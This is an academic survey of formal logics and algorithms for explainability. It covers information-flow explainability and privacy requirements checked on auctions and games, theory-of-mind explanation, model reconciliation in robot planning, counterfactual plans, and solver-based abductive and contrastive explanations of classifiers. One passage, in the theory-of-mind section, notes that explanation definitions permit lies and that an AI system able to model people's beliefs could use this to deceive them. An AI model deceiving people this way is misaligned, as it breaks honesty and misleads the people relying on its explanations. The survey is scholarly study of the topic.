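*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) treats explainability as a property of a whole system. Security researchers already specify which information must not reach whom, whereas an explainability requirement specifies that information about an event's cause must reach a particular agent by a particular time.

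The system has finitely many states. At each step, the agents act and the system produces outputs. A trace is a complete record of these actions and outputs over an infinite number of steps. Every agent observes her own actions, and perhaps some outputs and some actions of others. Her knowledge depends on everything she has observed so far:

K p is true for an agent on a trace at step i if and only if p is true at step i on every trace of the system that gives her the same observations at every step up to i.

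Logicians call this perfect recall. The agent never forgets an observation and always knows how many steps have passed. In an interpreted system, her local state would contain her whole history of observations.

The definition of a cause must account for timing, because an action may work at one step and fail at the next. Let ψ be an effect that occurs at step i, and let A be the set of actions that we allow to vary while all others stay fixed. An alternative sequence of the actions in A belongs to the temporal cause of ψ if ψ would still have occurred at step i after any subset of the changes that lead to this sequence, including all of them. The cause is therefore a property of sequences of actions. Preventing ψ with as few changes as possible requires making the sequence lose this property.

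Finkbeiner and colleagues call their logic YLTL². In it, X ⇝_A ψ means that X is the temporal cause of ψ in terms of the actions in A, and □ means "at every step". (The symbol has nothing to do with implicit belief here.) The basic requirement is:

□(ψ → ∃X K(X ⇝_A ψ))

The requirement is that whenever ψ occurs, there is some property X that the agent knows to be its cause. It must quantify over X because a cause can involve any number of steps, so a designer could not list all possible causes in advance. Three versions of the requirement differ in the choice of A.

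| Version | A contains | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | her own actions | how her own conduct brought about ψ |
| External | everyone else's actions | how the others' conduct brought about ψ |
| Full | all actions | how everyone's conduct together brought about ψ |

Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that any system that meets the full requirement also meets the other two, because the cause in terms of all the actions determines the cause in terms of some of them. Their examples show that neither the internal nor the external requirement implies the other.

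None of the three formulas includes the condition that the agent knows ψ has occurred. In a deterministic system, that condition would be redundant because, by another of their theorems, an agent who knows the cause of something that has occurred also knows that it has occurred. If chance plays a part, the agent may know that something could have happened by chance without being sure that it did.

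### How one signal can explain a lost auction

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls at every step while the auction is open. The first person to bid wins, and ties are broken at random. Suppose three people take part.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | open | open | open | closed |
| Bidder 1 | waits | waits | bids | loses |
| Bidder 2 | waits | bids | waits | wins |
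| Bidder 3 | waits | waits | bids | loses |

Bidder 1 would have won if she had bid at step 1. If she had bid at step 2, she would have tied with Bidder 2 and might have won. In terms of her own actions, the cause of her loss is that she did not bid at step 1 or step 2. Finkbeiner and colleagues consider three versions of the auction and ask whether she knows this cause in each.

In the blind auction, she sees only her own bids, whether she has won and whether the auction is open. She would have seen the same if Bidder 2 had bid at step 1. In that case a bid at step 2 would have been too late, and the cause of her loss would have been only that she did not bid at step 1. No single X is the cause on both traces, so the blind auction violates the internal requirement.

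In the public auction, she sees everybody's bids, so she knows the cause. Only the random choice that breaks a tie is hidden from her. If she ties for the first bid and loses, the result could have been different without any change to her bids, so the cause is the empty set, and she knows that too. The public auction therefore meets the requirement, but it reveals who bid what and when.

The third version adds one output to the blind auction. When the first bid comes in, the auctioneer sends everyone a signal, without saying who made the bid. In the example, the signal comes at step 2. Bidder 1 now knows that any bid after step 2 was too late, and that a bid at step 1 or 2 might have won. This is true whoever made the first bid, so the cause of her loss is the same on every trace she considers possible. The signal works like the news about the trains, which let Anna learn about the puncture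 by ruling out the breakdown.

The same logic can express privacy. Finkbeiner and colleagues require that Bidder 1 never knows that Bidder 2 is bidding, or □¬K₁(b₂), where K₁ stands for Bidder 1's knowledge and b₂ for "Bidder 2 is bidding". The blind auction meets this requirement and the public one violates it. The auction with the signal meets it if there are at least three bidders, because the first bid might always have come from Bidder 3. With two bidders, Bidder 1 can infer from the signal that Bidder 2 has bid, unless she has just bid herself.

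The formula does not prevent Bidder 1 from knowing that Bidder 2 is *not* bidding. While the auction is open and no signal has come, she knows that nobody has bid. A designer who wanted to keep this secret too would need a stronger requirement, which the auction with the signal would violate.

### What the experiments found

Finkbeiner and colleagues wrote a prototype that checks such requirements automatically, using the existing model checker AutoHyper. They ran it on an Apple computer with 36 GB of memory and varied the number of bidders in the auctions from two to five. The times below are the ranges across the three versions.

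| Requirement | Blind | Public | With signal | Seconds, 2 bidders | Seconds, 5 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | violated | met | met | 0.8–0.9 | 7.2–8.0 |
| External | violated | met | violated | 0.9–1.0 | 9.5–9.9 |
| Full | violated | met | violated | 0.8–1.0 | 10.3–10.4 |
| Privacy | met | violated | met, except with 2 bidders | 0.2–0.3 | 0.2–1.2 |

The auction with the signal violates the external requirement because Bidder 1 does not know whose bids came before hers, which is what the privacy requirement was meant to hide.

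In Rock Paper Scissors, each player sees her own move and the result but not the other player's move. All three explainability requirements still hold. A player who loses with rock knows that her opponent played paper and that scissors would have won. Because players can infer each other's moves in this way, the game violates a privacy requirement that nobody should know that the other player chose rock unless the round was a draw.

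Some people play with a fourth move, "well", which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock then cannot tell whether her opponent played paper or well, so she doesn't know whether scissors or paper would have won. This version violates the internal requirement but meets the external one, because she still knows which of her opponent's moves her rock would have beaten. It also meets the privacy requirement, because the extra move hides the opponent's choice, which is also why the loser lacks an explanation.

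In the third game, a form of Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and they all win if the coins match. Players see only their own coin and the result. With more than two players, this information is not enough to meet any of the explainability requirements. Finkbeiner and colleagues then added a "blame" signal, which a player receives if hers was the only coin that did not match. The signal is enough to meet the internal requirement for any number of players. But it also lets the blamed player work out everyone else's coin, which violates the requirement that a losing player should not know Player 2's choice.

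No signal could avoid this. If a player knows that she would have won by turning over her own coin, she knows that all the other coins matched each other and differed from hers. In this game, knowing the internal cause of a loss can therefore mean knowing another player's secret. The auction allowed a compromise only because Bidder 1's best action depended on when the first bid came, not on who made it. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe the trade-off between explainability and privacy as inherent and leave its general rules to future work. The two games suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a compromise is possible when different secrets lead to the same cause.

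### The cost of checking

The systems in these experiments had up to several thousand states. Matching Pennies with twelve players, for example, has 4,096 transitions between states. The time needed to check the explainability requirements grew polynomially with the size of the system, but that size grows exponentially with the number of players or bidders.

An algorithm can check these requirements, even though the variable X ranges over sets of traces and model checking is undecidable when such quantifiers are unrestricted. An effect has exactly one temporal cause at any given point, so the algorithm only has to check that this cause is the same at all the points the agent cannot tell apart, without searching for X.

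For arbitrary formulas, the algorithm's memory use is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it. The tower gets higher as knowledge operators and causal statements are nested more deeply. The three explainability requirements have little nesting, and for them memory use is exponential only in the length of the effect ψ.

Finkbeiner and colleagues first claimed that the algorithm worked for the whole logic. They later found that it can approve a system that violates a formula containing certain disjunctions, so the corrected version of the paper claims correctness only for a fragment of the logic. This fragment includes all the requirements above.

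### A recruiter's hidden preference

A companion paper, *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025), uses counterfactuals instead of temporal causes. A hyperproperty is a property that relates several runs of a system. Explainability is a hyperproperty because whether someone knows why an event happened depends on what happens in other runs that look the same to them.

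In its main example, applicants apply to a company in rounds. Each applicant has a line of work (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender. The recruiter chooses a preferred line of work and a preferred gender at the same moment as the applicant applies, and makes an offer if both match. The applicant sees these preferences afterwards in the explainable version of the system, but never in the unexplainable one. She can't guarantee herself an offer in either version, so the two differ only in what she can learn.

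Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. The internal requirement is that whenever there is no offer, there are two specific attributes that the applicant knows might have got her one. Finkbeiner and Siber follow the philosopher David Lewis in taking "might" to mean that she gets an offer in at least one of the most similar runs in which she has these attributes. In the explainable system, she knows that she would have got an offer as a woman applying for sales. In the unexplainable system, she cannot rule out that the recruiter wanted a woman for accounting, and no pair of attributes works in both cases. She still meets a weaker requirement, which is to know that some attributes would have led to an offer, without knowing which.

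This approach sets a lower standard than temporal causes do. In the blind auction, a losing bidder knows that she might have won by bidding as soon as the auction opened, since nobody can bid earlier. Knowing this one change would satisfy a requirement modelled on the hiring example. The causal requirement is still not met, because she does not know how long she could have waited, which is probably what she most wants to know in an auction with a falling price.

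The two papers also differ in how considering more actions affects the explainability requirement. Finkbeiner and Siber's "general" requirement is easier to satisfy than the internal one, because an explanation can mention the recruiter's choices as well as the applicant's. If the recruiter wants an accountant and the applicant cannot become one, nothing she could have done explains the refusal, but she may still know that she would have got an offer if the recruiter had wanted someone for IT. The full requirement in YLTL² is harder to satisfy than the internal one, because a single cause has to take all the actions into account.

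Finkbeiner and Siber let each agent have its own standard of similarity. A designer can use this to exclude runs in which the applicant's gender is different, on the grounds that she cannot act on an explanation that mentions it. But if the recruiter wanted a man, her gender is the whole explanation. Under the restricted standard she has no explanation of the refusal, while the recruiter, whose standard includes those runs, knows that a man would have got the offer. The restriction makes sense for someone who wants to know how to apply next time, but it would be a poor choice in a law against discrimination.

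Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can check any formula of their logic on a system with finitely many states. Their method has non-elementary complexity, and they report no experiments.

### Information that nobody has put to use

An objection to all these guarantees is that a person may never infer what follows from her observations. To know why she lost, Bidder 1 has to remember the step at which the signal came, understand the rules of the auction and work out which bids would have been early enough. The logic assumes all this. K ranges only over the traces of the actual system, so every agent knows exactly how the system works, and logical omniscience means that she also knows everything that follows from what she knows.

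This makes the guarantee nearly useless on its own for a complicated system. Suppose a lender publishes the code and weights of a large neural network, and every applicant knows what data the network received about her. Only one outcome is then compatible with her data, and she can in principle calculate what would have happened if the data had been different. By the formal definition, she knows the cause of her refusal, even though in practice she has a file of several billion numbers.

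A violation of the requirement is much more informative. If two traces give a person the same observations but have different causes, she cannot tell from those observations which cause is right, however intelligent she is. So the requirement is best understood as a necessary condition for explainability. It can show that a system withholds too much information, as the blind auction does, but not that users will understand the system.

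The same idealisation is an advantage for privacy. Although overestimating how much people infer is dangerous when the aim is to explain something to them, it is a cautious assumption when the aim is to keep something from them. If a perfect reasoner could not find out from the signal that Bidder 2 had bid, a real bidder could not either.

This suggests a partial answer to the objection. The auctioneer could send Bidder 1 a message that states the conclusion: "You might have won if you had bid at step 2 or earlier." In the model, the message deletes no possible worlds, because it follows from what she has already observed, so it cannot violate a privacy requirement that the system already met. A designer can first use the model checker to settle what information people should get, and then have the system do the reasoning for them. The system would still have to compute the cause, which can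 take a lot of computation for complicated effects, and someone would have to check whether people understand the message.

Neither paper investigates this. Finkbeiner and colleagues regard designing systems that explain themselves to people as an interdisciplinary problem outside their scope, and Finkbeiner and Siber set aside which explanations are relevant to a human user. Spelling out the conclusion would help a bidder who forgets things or reasons slowly, but it would be less helpful to one who misunderstands the rules and thinks, for example, that the last bid wins. She would probably find the message baffling, and the logic cannot represent her because none of its agents can have a false belief about how the system works.

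## Explaining by correcting what the user believes about the system

A bidder who thinks that the last bid wins needs somebody to correct her belief about the rules before she can understand why she lost. Learning more about the other bids will not help her. Some researchers apply this model to explanation in general. They hold that people need explanations because their beliefs differ from the explainer's, and that a successful explanation removes the difference. To find such an explanation, the explainer has to represent the recipient's beliefs as well as its own. The ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to oneself and others is called theory of mind.

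### What the explainer has to know about the recipient

In *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020) imagine three housemates. Mary and Bob find a hole in the roof while Tom is away. That night it rains and the floor gets wet. Bob sleeps in a windowless room and doesn't notice the rain. Tom notices it on his way home but doesn't know about the hole. In the morning, Mary explains the wet floor to Bob by telling him it rained, and to Tom by telling him there is a hole in the roof.

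In their formal account, every agent i has an epistemic state and a revision operator, which determines the agent's new state after it accepts a statement. The state can be a set of possible worlds, but it can also be a neural network or a human brain, as long as it settles which sentences the agent believes. Bᵢβ means that agent i believes β, and [α]ᵢφ means that φ is true after agent i revises its beliefs by α. The definition is:

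α explains β to agent i if and only if [α]ᵢ(Bᵢβ ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥) is true.

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction. So α explains β if accepting α would lead the agent to believe β without making its beliefs inconsistent.

Revision matters because an explanation can contradict what the recipient believes. Bob believes that there is a hole in the roof, that it did not rain and that the floor is dry. An older logical definition requires an explanation to be consistent with the recipient's beliefs, so "it rained" could not explain anything to him. If revision is allowed, he can accept that it rained, but he must also stop believing either that there is a hole or that the floor is dry. If he is more sure that the floor is dry, he may conclude that somebody has already mended the roof, and Mary has failed to explain anything. She therefore has to know both what Bob believes and how he revises his beliefs.

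Mary relies on her belief that α explains β to Bob, which may be false. Shvo and colleagues call her epistemic state adequate with respect to Bob if, for every α, she believes that α explains β to him exactly when it does. They describe three ways in which her epistemic state can be inadequate.

| Mary's mistake about Bob | What she tells him | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She has forgotten that he knows about the hole. | It rained, and there is a hole in the roof. | He understands, but has heard more than he needed. |
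| She confuses him with Tom. | There is a hole in the roof. | He still doesn't believe that the floor is wet. |
| She thinks he already knows that the floor is wet. | Nothing | He goes on believing that the floor is dry. |

In the last case, Mary fails to notice what Shvo and colleagues call a discrepancy, a statement that one agent believes to be true and the other believes to be false. An explainer who notices a discrepancy can offer an explanation before being asked. An explainer who is unsure what the recipient believes can ask her questions or look for an explanation that works for every set of beliefs she might have.

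The definition allows Mary to lie. If Bob would believe that Tom poured water on the floor, this explains the wet floor to him, even if it is false. Shvo and colleagues treat truthfulness as one of several criteria for preferring one explanation to another, along with brevity and plausibility. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, warn that an AI system that can model what people believe could use this ability to deceive them.

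The definition is also too weak in another way. If Bob simply takes Mary's word for it that the floor is wet, then "the floor is wet" counts as an explanation of the wet floor for him. If he has already seen the wet floor, any remark that leaves his belief intact counts as an explanation, even one about the weather in Paris. Halpern and Pearl's requirement that an explanation cite a cause would exclude such remarks. Shvo and colleagues' account therefore describes how an explanation changes a recipient's beliefs better than it specifies which changes amount to understanding why.

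### Sending the smallest correction

In automated planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Earlier explanations showed that the plan was right according to the program's own model of the task. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues call this a "soliloquy" and argue that it is useless to a person whose model of the task is different. In model reconciliation, the system instead suggests changes to the person's model so that the plan is optimal in that model too.

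A planning model consists of the facts at the start, the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs, and a goal. Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the model that the person uses to judge the robot's plan π. The explanation is then the cheapest set of corrections E such that

π is an optimal plan in M_H + E.

The cost of E might simply be the number of corrections. Each correction changes a fact about the initial state, a precondition or effect of an action, or part of the goal.

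*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rescue robot that has to get from point P1 to point P17 in a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an out-of-date map.

| | Robot's map (correct) | Commander's map | Does the explanation mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from P2 to P3 | clear | blocked | yes |
| Passage from P16 to P17 | blocked | clear | yes |
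| Door at P8 | unlocked | locked | no |

The robot's best route goes through P2 and P3, but the commander expects it to go through P16. If the robot reported only that the passage from P16 was blocked, the commander would think the robot was about to drive into another blocked passage. If it reported only that the passage from P2 was clear, the commander would accept that the route was possible but still think the route through P16 was better. The robot therefore has to make both corrections. It doesn't have to correct the commander's mistaken belief about the door, which doesn't affect whether this plan is optimal.

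The robot can also choose a plan that needs less explaining. Sreedharan and colleagues gave most actions a cost of 10. Their planner chose the best route and sent both corrections when each message cost 1, but when each message cost 100, it sent the robot through the door at P8. The commander would see the door open and realise it had been unlocked, so the robot had to report only the blocked passage at P16.

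These messages are epistemic in the sense that they change what the commander believes and leave the building as it is. Sreedharan and colleagues accordingly classify the problem as epistemic planning, but of a very restricted kind:

- Every message is public.
- The robot has beliefs about the commander's beliefs, but there is no deeper nesting.
- Belief operators apply only to simple facts and their negations.
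- The commander believes each fact to be either true or false, and is never undecided.
- The robot knows everything that the commander believes.

With these restrictions, the planner needs one extra variable for each fact, to record whether the commander believes it, and others to record which corrections the robot has made. An ordinary planner can then find corrections and a plan that works in both the robot's model and the commander's corrected model. In the worst case, this is no harder than ordinary planning. The plan may not be optimal in the commander's corrected model, so Sreedharan and colleagues added a separate test for that to the planner. The restrictions rule out cases where the commander is unsure whether a passage is clear or the robot is unsure what she thinks.

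There may be several smallest corrections to a user's beliefs. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some of them more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

Model reconciliation is less helpful to someone who has the right model but can't work out what follows from it. Suppose the commander's map is correct but she hasn't noticed that the robot's route is the best one. The plan is already optimal in her model, so the smallest correction contains no changes. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that such users need help with the reasoning itself. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) offers an alternative in which the user asks a contrastive question and the planner treats it as an extra constraint. For example, the commander could ask for a route that avoids P2 and compare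 it with the robot's plan.

### Belle's counterfactual plans

*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) connects reconciliation with counterfactual explanation. In the simplest case, an agent has a plan that leads to an outcome, and the explanation is the closest executable plan that leads to the opposite outcome. Suppose a robot picks up a sturdy object h and drops it, and h does not break. The robot can also quench objects, cooling them so rapidly that they become fragile. The counterfactual explanation is then "pick up h, quench it, drop it", which breaks h.

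Belle defines the "closest" plan by comparing first the lengths of the plans and then the number of changeable properties their actions involve. Belle uses both measures because the second alone would allow the robot to pick up and drop an unrelated object first. The length measure is still crude, because it assigns a distance of zero to any two plans with the same number of steps, even if they share no actions.

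The simple version says nothing about what the robot believes. To add this, Belle uses a logic of action with two further operators:

- Bφ means, as before, that the agent believes φ. Belle calls this "known" and writes it K, but the logic allows φ to be false, so B is the appropriate letter here.
- Oφ means that φ is all the agent knows, or that φ is "only-known". The agent then believes whatever follows from φ and, if ψ is an ordinary statement about the world that does not follow from φ, does not believe ψ.

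O is useful because a list of beliefs does not by itself imply that the agent has no others. With O, we can prove that the agent is ignorant of something. The complete description of a problem is:

Σ = Σ₀ ∧ Σdyn ∧ O(Σ₀′ ∧ Σdyn)

Σ₀ contains the facts that are true at the start, Σ₀′ contains the facts that the agent believes at the start, and Σdyn contains the rules for how actions work. Separating Σ₀ from Σ₀′ distinguishes [δ]φ, which means that φ is true after plan δ, from [δ]Bφ, which means that the agent believes φ after plan δ.

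In Belle's blocks world, dropping a fragile object breaks it, and all glass objects are fragile. The robot knows these rules and correctly believes that object c is glass. Object d is also glass, but the robot does not know this. Suppose we want the robot to break d and know that it has done so. Its plan δ is to pick up d and drop it.

1. Since d is made of glass, it is fragile and breaks when dropped. So [δ]*broken(d)* is true.
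2. Nothing in Σ₀′ implies that d is made of glass. Because the robot only-knows Σ₀′ and the rules, it does not believe that d is made of glass.
3. It therefore does not believe that d is broken after the plan, so [δ]B*broken(d)* is false.

One way to repair this is to add a missing action, so that the robot checks whether d is made of glass before dropping it. Checking doesn't change d, but the robot now knows that d will break. The other way is to add missing knowledge by telling the robot that d is made of glass. The explanation is then the smallest true statement that would make [δ]B*broken(d)* true if we added it to Σ₀′. Belle suggests adding knowledge only when no extra sensing action would be enough.

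Sometimes an explanation has to supply both a fact and a plan. Suppose quenching works only on metal, an object h is made of metal, and we want the robot to break h. The robot has to quench h first, but it does not know that it can. The explanation then consists of the statement "h is metal" and the plan "pick up h, quench it, drop it". Belle uses this example to compare three kinds of agent.

| The agent has | What it believes about the metal | Explanation |
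|---|---|---|
| partial truths: some of the true facts | nothing | h is metal; quench it before dropping it |
| weakened truths: statements that follow from the facts but say less | h or d is metal | the same |
| false beliefs | h is not metal | the same, and the agent must give up the belief that h is not metal |

In the last case, adding the true statement would not be enough, because the robot would then believe both that h is metal and that h is not metal. Since these beliefs are inconsistent, it would count as believing everything, including that h is broken. The definition for false beliefs therefore requires the smallest pair of a truth to add and a falsehood to remove.

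An explanation can be shorter if the robot only has to consider it possible that h will break. A robot that knows nothing about the metal already considers it possible that h is metal, so it only needs to be told to quench h before dropping it. A robot that believes h is not metal still needs that belief corrected.

Here the user corrects the robot, whereas in the rescue example the robot corrected the commander. Belle treats the user's knowledge as the truth, so the logic needs belief operators for only one agent. One could swap the roles by letting Σ₀ contain the system's information and Σ₀′ the user's beliefs. But the system would then be right by definition, so the logic could not represent an explainer who, like Mary, makes mistakes.

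Belle also assumes, for simplicity, that the agent has correct beliefs about how actions work. This excludes the bidder who misunderstands the rules of the auction. Model reconciliation can represent the bidder's mistake, because a correction can change the preconditions and effects of an action. Belle's paper consists of definitions and small examples, with no implementation or experiments.

### Learning from feedback what the recipient can follow

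A system rarely starts with a full account of the recipient's beliefs. In *Providing personalized Explanations*, Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023) describe a system that builds one during a conversation. They use justification logic, from which Xu and colleagues adapted their operator for knowing why. They treat an explanation as a tree of statements that leads step by step from hypotheses to a claim. The recipient understands the explanation if and only if she can justify every hypothesis and every step.

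Suppose a user asks a chatbot why he should drink more water. The chatbot has no information about him and answers that being sick can cause fluid loss, and that drinking water replaces the lost fluid. The user marks each statement 1 if he can justify it from the explanation and 0 if he can't.

| Statement | Feedback | What the chatbot learns |
|---|---|---|
| You are sick. | 1 | He can justify this. |
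| You are losing fluid. | 0 | He can't follow the step from sickness to fluid loss. |
| You should drink more water. | 0 | Nothing about the step from fluid loss to drinking, because he was already lost. |

The chatbot can now either explain why sickness leads to fluid loss or support the original claim another way. It discards any explanation with a part it knows he can't justify. Of the rest, it chooses the one with the fewest parts it is unsure about, breaking ties by the fewest steps. An explanation of fluid loss would be long, so the chatbot says that being sick makes him thirsty, and that he should therefore drink more water. He marks all three statements with 1 and the conversation ends.

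Luo and colleagues prove that if the system is aware of some explanation the recipient can understand, there is a conversation following these rules that ends with her justifying the claim. The proof assumes that her feedback is truthful, so the system never discards an explanation she could follow. It also assumes that each claim has only finitely many explanations, so the system eventually reaches one that works.

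This method helps people who have the right information but have not drawn the conclusion. In the auction model, a message that spelled out why the bidder had lost made no difference, but here such a message gives her a justification she did not have before. However, the agents in this logic have no false beliefs, so the method cannot correct a misconception. It also requires people to judge their own understanding accurately, because a user who wrongly thinks he follows a step will end the conversation too early.

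Luo and colleagues note that understanding an explanation is different from accepting it. A policeman understands a driver who says he was speeding because he was on his way to a party, but does not accept this as a reason.

### Goals, intentions and robots that track beliefs

A user can also be wrong about what a system is trying to do. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) extends Khan and Lespérance's logic of causes, which covered what agents know but not what motivates them. In the extended logic, an action can be the cause of an agent's intention. Suppose a rescue drone intends to fly to a certain building because its controller asked it to. If an observer thought the drone had chosen the building by itself, an explanation that cited the controller's request would correct that belief.

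*On Explaining Agent Behaviour via Root Cause Analysis* (Khan and Rostamigiv, 2023) continues this work and grounds it explicitly in theory of mind. A related abstract, *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Rostamigiv and Khan), leaves recognising an agent's goals to a separate module, which it treats as a black box. If that module gets the goal wrong, the explanation will presumably be wrong too.

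*Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) combines belief tracking with action. In its main example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person gets coffee or orange juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks any combination is fine.

The robot's model contains two worlds, each with its own list of constraints on the task. The rule about containers is on the list in the actual world and missing in the other, which the person finds more plausible. The robot has several options:

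- It can wait for the person to choose a drink and then fetch the right container.
- It can explain the rule. If the person trusts the robot, this eliminates the world without the rule.
- It can announce that it intends the drink to be coffee, and fetch the mug.

The robot can also ask questions when it is unsure what the person wants. It chooses what to do by simulating what each agent would do from that agent's own point of view, up to three physical actions ahead. Each explanation or question multiplies an option's score by 0.9, and each announcement of intent multiplies it by 0.85, so the robot adapts silently when this is just as likely to succeed.

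Zhang and Williams tested their program, EPike, on simulated teams of two agents, using both hand-made tasks, such as preparing breakfast, and randomly generated ones. They compared it with a version of an earlier program, Pike, which assumes that everyone shares its beliefs. On the random tasks, EPike succeeded more often when it had enough time to compute, and it always failed less often. When it did not succeed, it usually had not found a good action in time.

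No people took part in these tests, and both members of each team ran the same program. EPike also started with a model of what its partner might believe. The results therefore support tracking a partner's beliefs once a robot has some idea of them, but they do not show that a robot could work out what a person believes. *MindPower* (2025), a benchmark for embodied agents based on models that process images and text, comes closer to this problem because its tests include correcting people's false beliefs.

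### Whether reconciliation needs belief operators

Belle concedes that some forms of reconciliation work without belief operators. In one such framework, the system and the user each have a logical theory of the task. If a plan reaches the goal according to the system's theory but not the user's, the system changes the user's theory until the plan reaches the goal according to both. The framework can require the plan to work in every state compatible with the user's theory, or in at least one. These options correspond to believing that the plan will work and considering it possible that it will, but the formulas contain no belief operators. Vasileiou (2025), who worked on that framework, takes logic-based explanation further in *Explainable Decision-Making*, which starts from the knowledge bases of a system and a user and adds uncertainty, dialogue, belief revision and explanations in natural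 language.

Belle still wants the operators because separating truth from belief makes it clearer how to adjust an agent's model when a plan fails. The plan may lack an action, or the agent's beliefs may be incomplete or false, and each problem has a different remedy. However, Belle does not give a case in which the other framework produces a wrong explanation.

The glass object d suggests a stronger argument. The original plan already breaks d, so if we ask only whether a plan reaches its goal, there is no reason to check what d is made of. The check matters because the robot has to know the result, and we need a formula about its beliefs to express that. In the rescue commander's case, by contrast, the robot knows her whole map and she has no doubts about it, so two lists of facts are enough to find the correction she needs.

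## The case for explaining classifiers without knowledge operators

Many researchers in explainable AI leave out the recipient's beliefs. They treat an explanation as a fact about the classifier, express the classifier in ordinary logic, and use a solver to find the explanation. A solver is a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues for this approach. The most popular explanation tools offer no guarantees, and one gave an explanation of a bank's decision that fitted both a refused application and an approved one. An explanation that guarantees the output cannot fit both. Finding such an explanation can be hard in theory, but Marques-Silva points out that modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. Using only simple, "interpretable"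 models would not remove the need for solvers, because even a decision tree can give reasons that include unnecessary features.

There is also a formal argument that the knowledge operator is redundant here. Someone who has the model considers only one classifier possible, so in the logic of black boxes K p is true for her exactly when p is. Her subjective abductive explanations are then the same as ordinary abductive explanations. Adding K makes the formulas longer and may increase the computation needed for reasoning, but it adds no facts about the classifier.

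### Dropping features one at a time

To find an abductive explanation, the solver starts with all the features of the case and tries to do without each in turn:

1. Hold every feature at its actual value.
2. Release one feature and ask the solver whether the output can now change. In other words, is there an input that agrees with the case on everything still held fixed but gets a different output?
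3. If there is no such input, leave the feature free. If there is one, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn.

The lender's program from the first section approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a permanent job and an income of at least £45,000. If we treat income as a yes-or-no feature, the rule has three features. Suppose an applicant has all three and gets the loan.

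| Feature released | Still held fixed | Could the program refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| job | income, guarantor | no | leave the job free |
| income | guarantor | no | leave the income free |
| guarantor | nothing | yes | fix the guarantor again |

The abductive explanation is that she has a guarantor. Testing each feature once is enough, because a feature that is necessary when some of the others are fixed is still necessary when fewer of them are.

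The order of the tests affects the explanation. If we release the guarantor first, the job and the income still ensure approval, so the guarantor stays free. Neither of the other two can then be released, so the explanation is that she has a permanent job and a sufficient income. Both explanations are correct, and neither contains an unnecessary condition.

The same method works for neural networks with numerical features. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes a version in which the solver works with linear constraints, and each free feature can take any value between a lower and an upper bound.

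### Two kinds of explanation, one calculation

A contrastive explanation of the same approval is a smallest set of features whose change could have lost her the loan. There are two such sets: the job together with the guarantor, and the income together with the guarantor.

| Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|
| guarantor | job, guarantor |
| job, income | income, guarantor |

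*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the abductive explanations of a classifier's output are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations shares at least one feature with each of them and contains no unnecessary features. The relation holds because a set of features guarantees the output if and only if changing only the other features cannot alter it. The set must therefore include at least one feature from every combination whose change could alter the output. The proof relies on a result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis.

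This relation lets a program list every explanation of both kinds. The 2020 paper reports complete lists for every case in six public datasets. The classifiers were tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many small decision trees. The average time per case ranged from 0.1 to 17 seconds across the datasets. The slowest dataset, on German credit applicants, averaged 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations per applicant.

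Such lists can expose a flaw that nobody was looking for. In another of the 2020 experiments, a classifier learned to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For a real 6, many of the contrastive explanations consisted of a single pixel near the edge of the image, so changing that pixel alone could reverse the classification. The generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges of its fakes, and the classifier had learned to rely on them. Finding this flaw did not require a model of anyone's knowledge.

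### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

Liu and Lorini define "if φ were true, ψ would be true" to hold when ψ is true at all the inputs closest to the actual one where φ is true. The closest are those that differ from the actual input in the fewest features. The definition comes from a modal logic, but it does not use the knowledge operator K, because its operators range over inputs rather than over what anyone considers possible.

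In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), Ignatiev and colleagues restate this definition in a form a solver can use. They collect all the closest inputs that get a different output and join their descriptions with "or". For the refused applicant, who had a permanent job, an income of £30,000 and no guarantor, this gives "if you had had a sufficient income or a guarantor, you would have got the loan".

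The number of closest inputs can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the 2026 paper also introduces conjunctive counterfactuals. These are the stricter explanations mentioned earlier. Each has three parts: the features to change, their new values, and the features that must keep their old values. The guarantee is that every input that meets these conditions gets a different output, whatever its other features are. Finding one takes two steps, both of which use the method of dropping features:

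1. Find a contrastive explanation of the refusal, together with an input that shows the change working. Here the explanation might be the income, and the input an applicant with a permanent job, a sufficient income and no guarantor.
2. Find an abductive explanation of that input's approval, without ever releasing the income. Releasing the job could lead to a refusal, so the job stays fixed. The guarantor can go.

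A sufficient income therefore secures the loan as long as she keeps her job. The procedure can safely skip testing the income because, by a theorem, the new output always has an abductive explanation that includes all the changed features. If one of those features were unnecessary, a smaller change would have been enough, and the set found in step 1 would not have been minimal.

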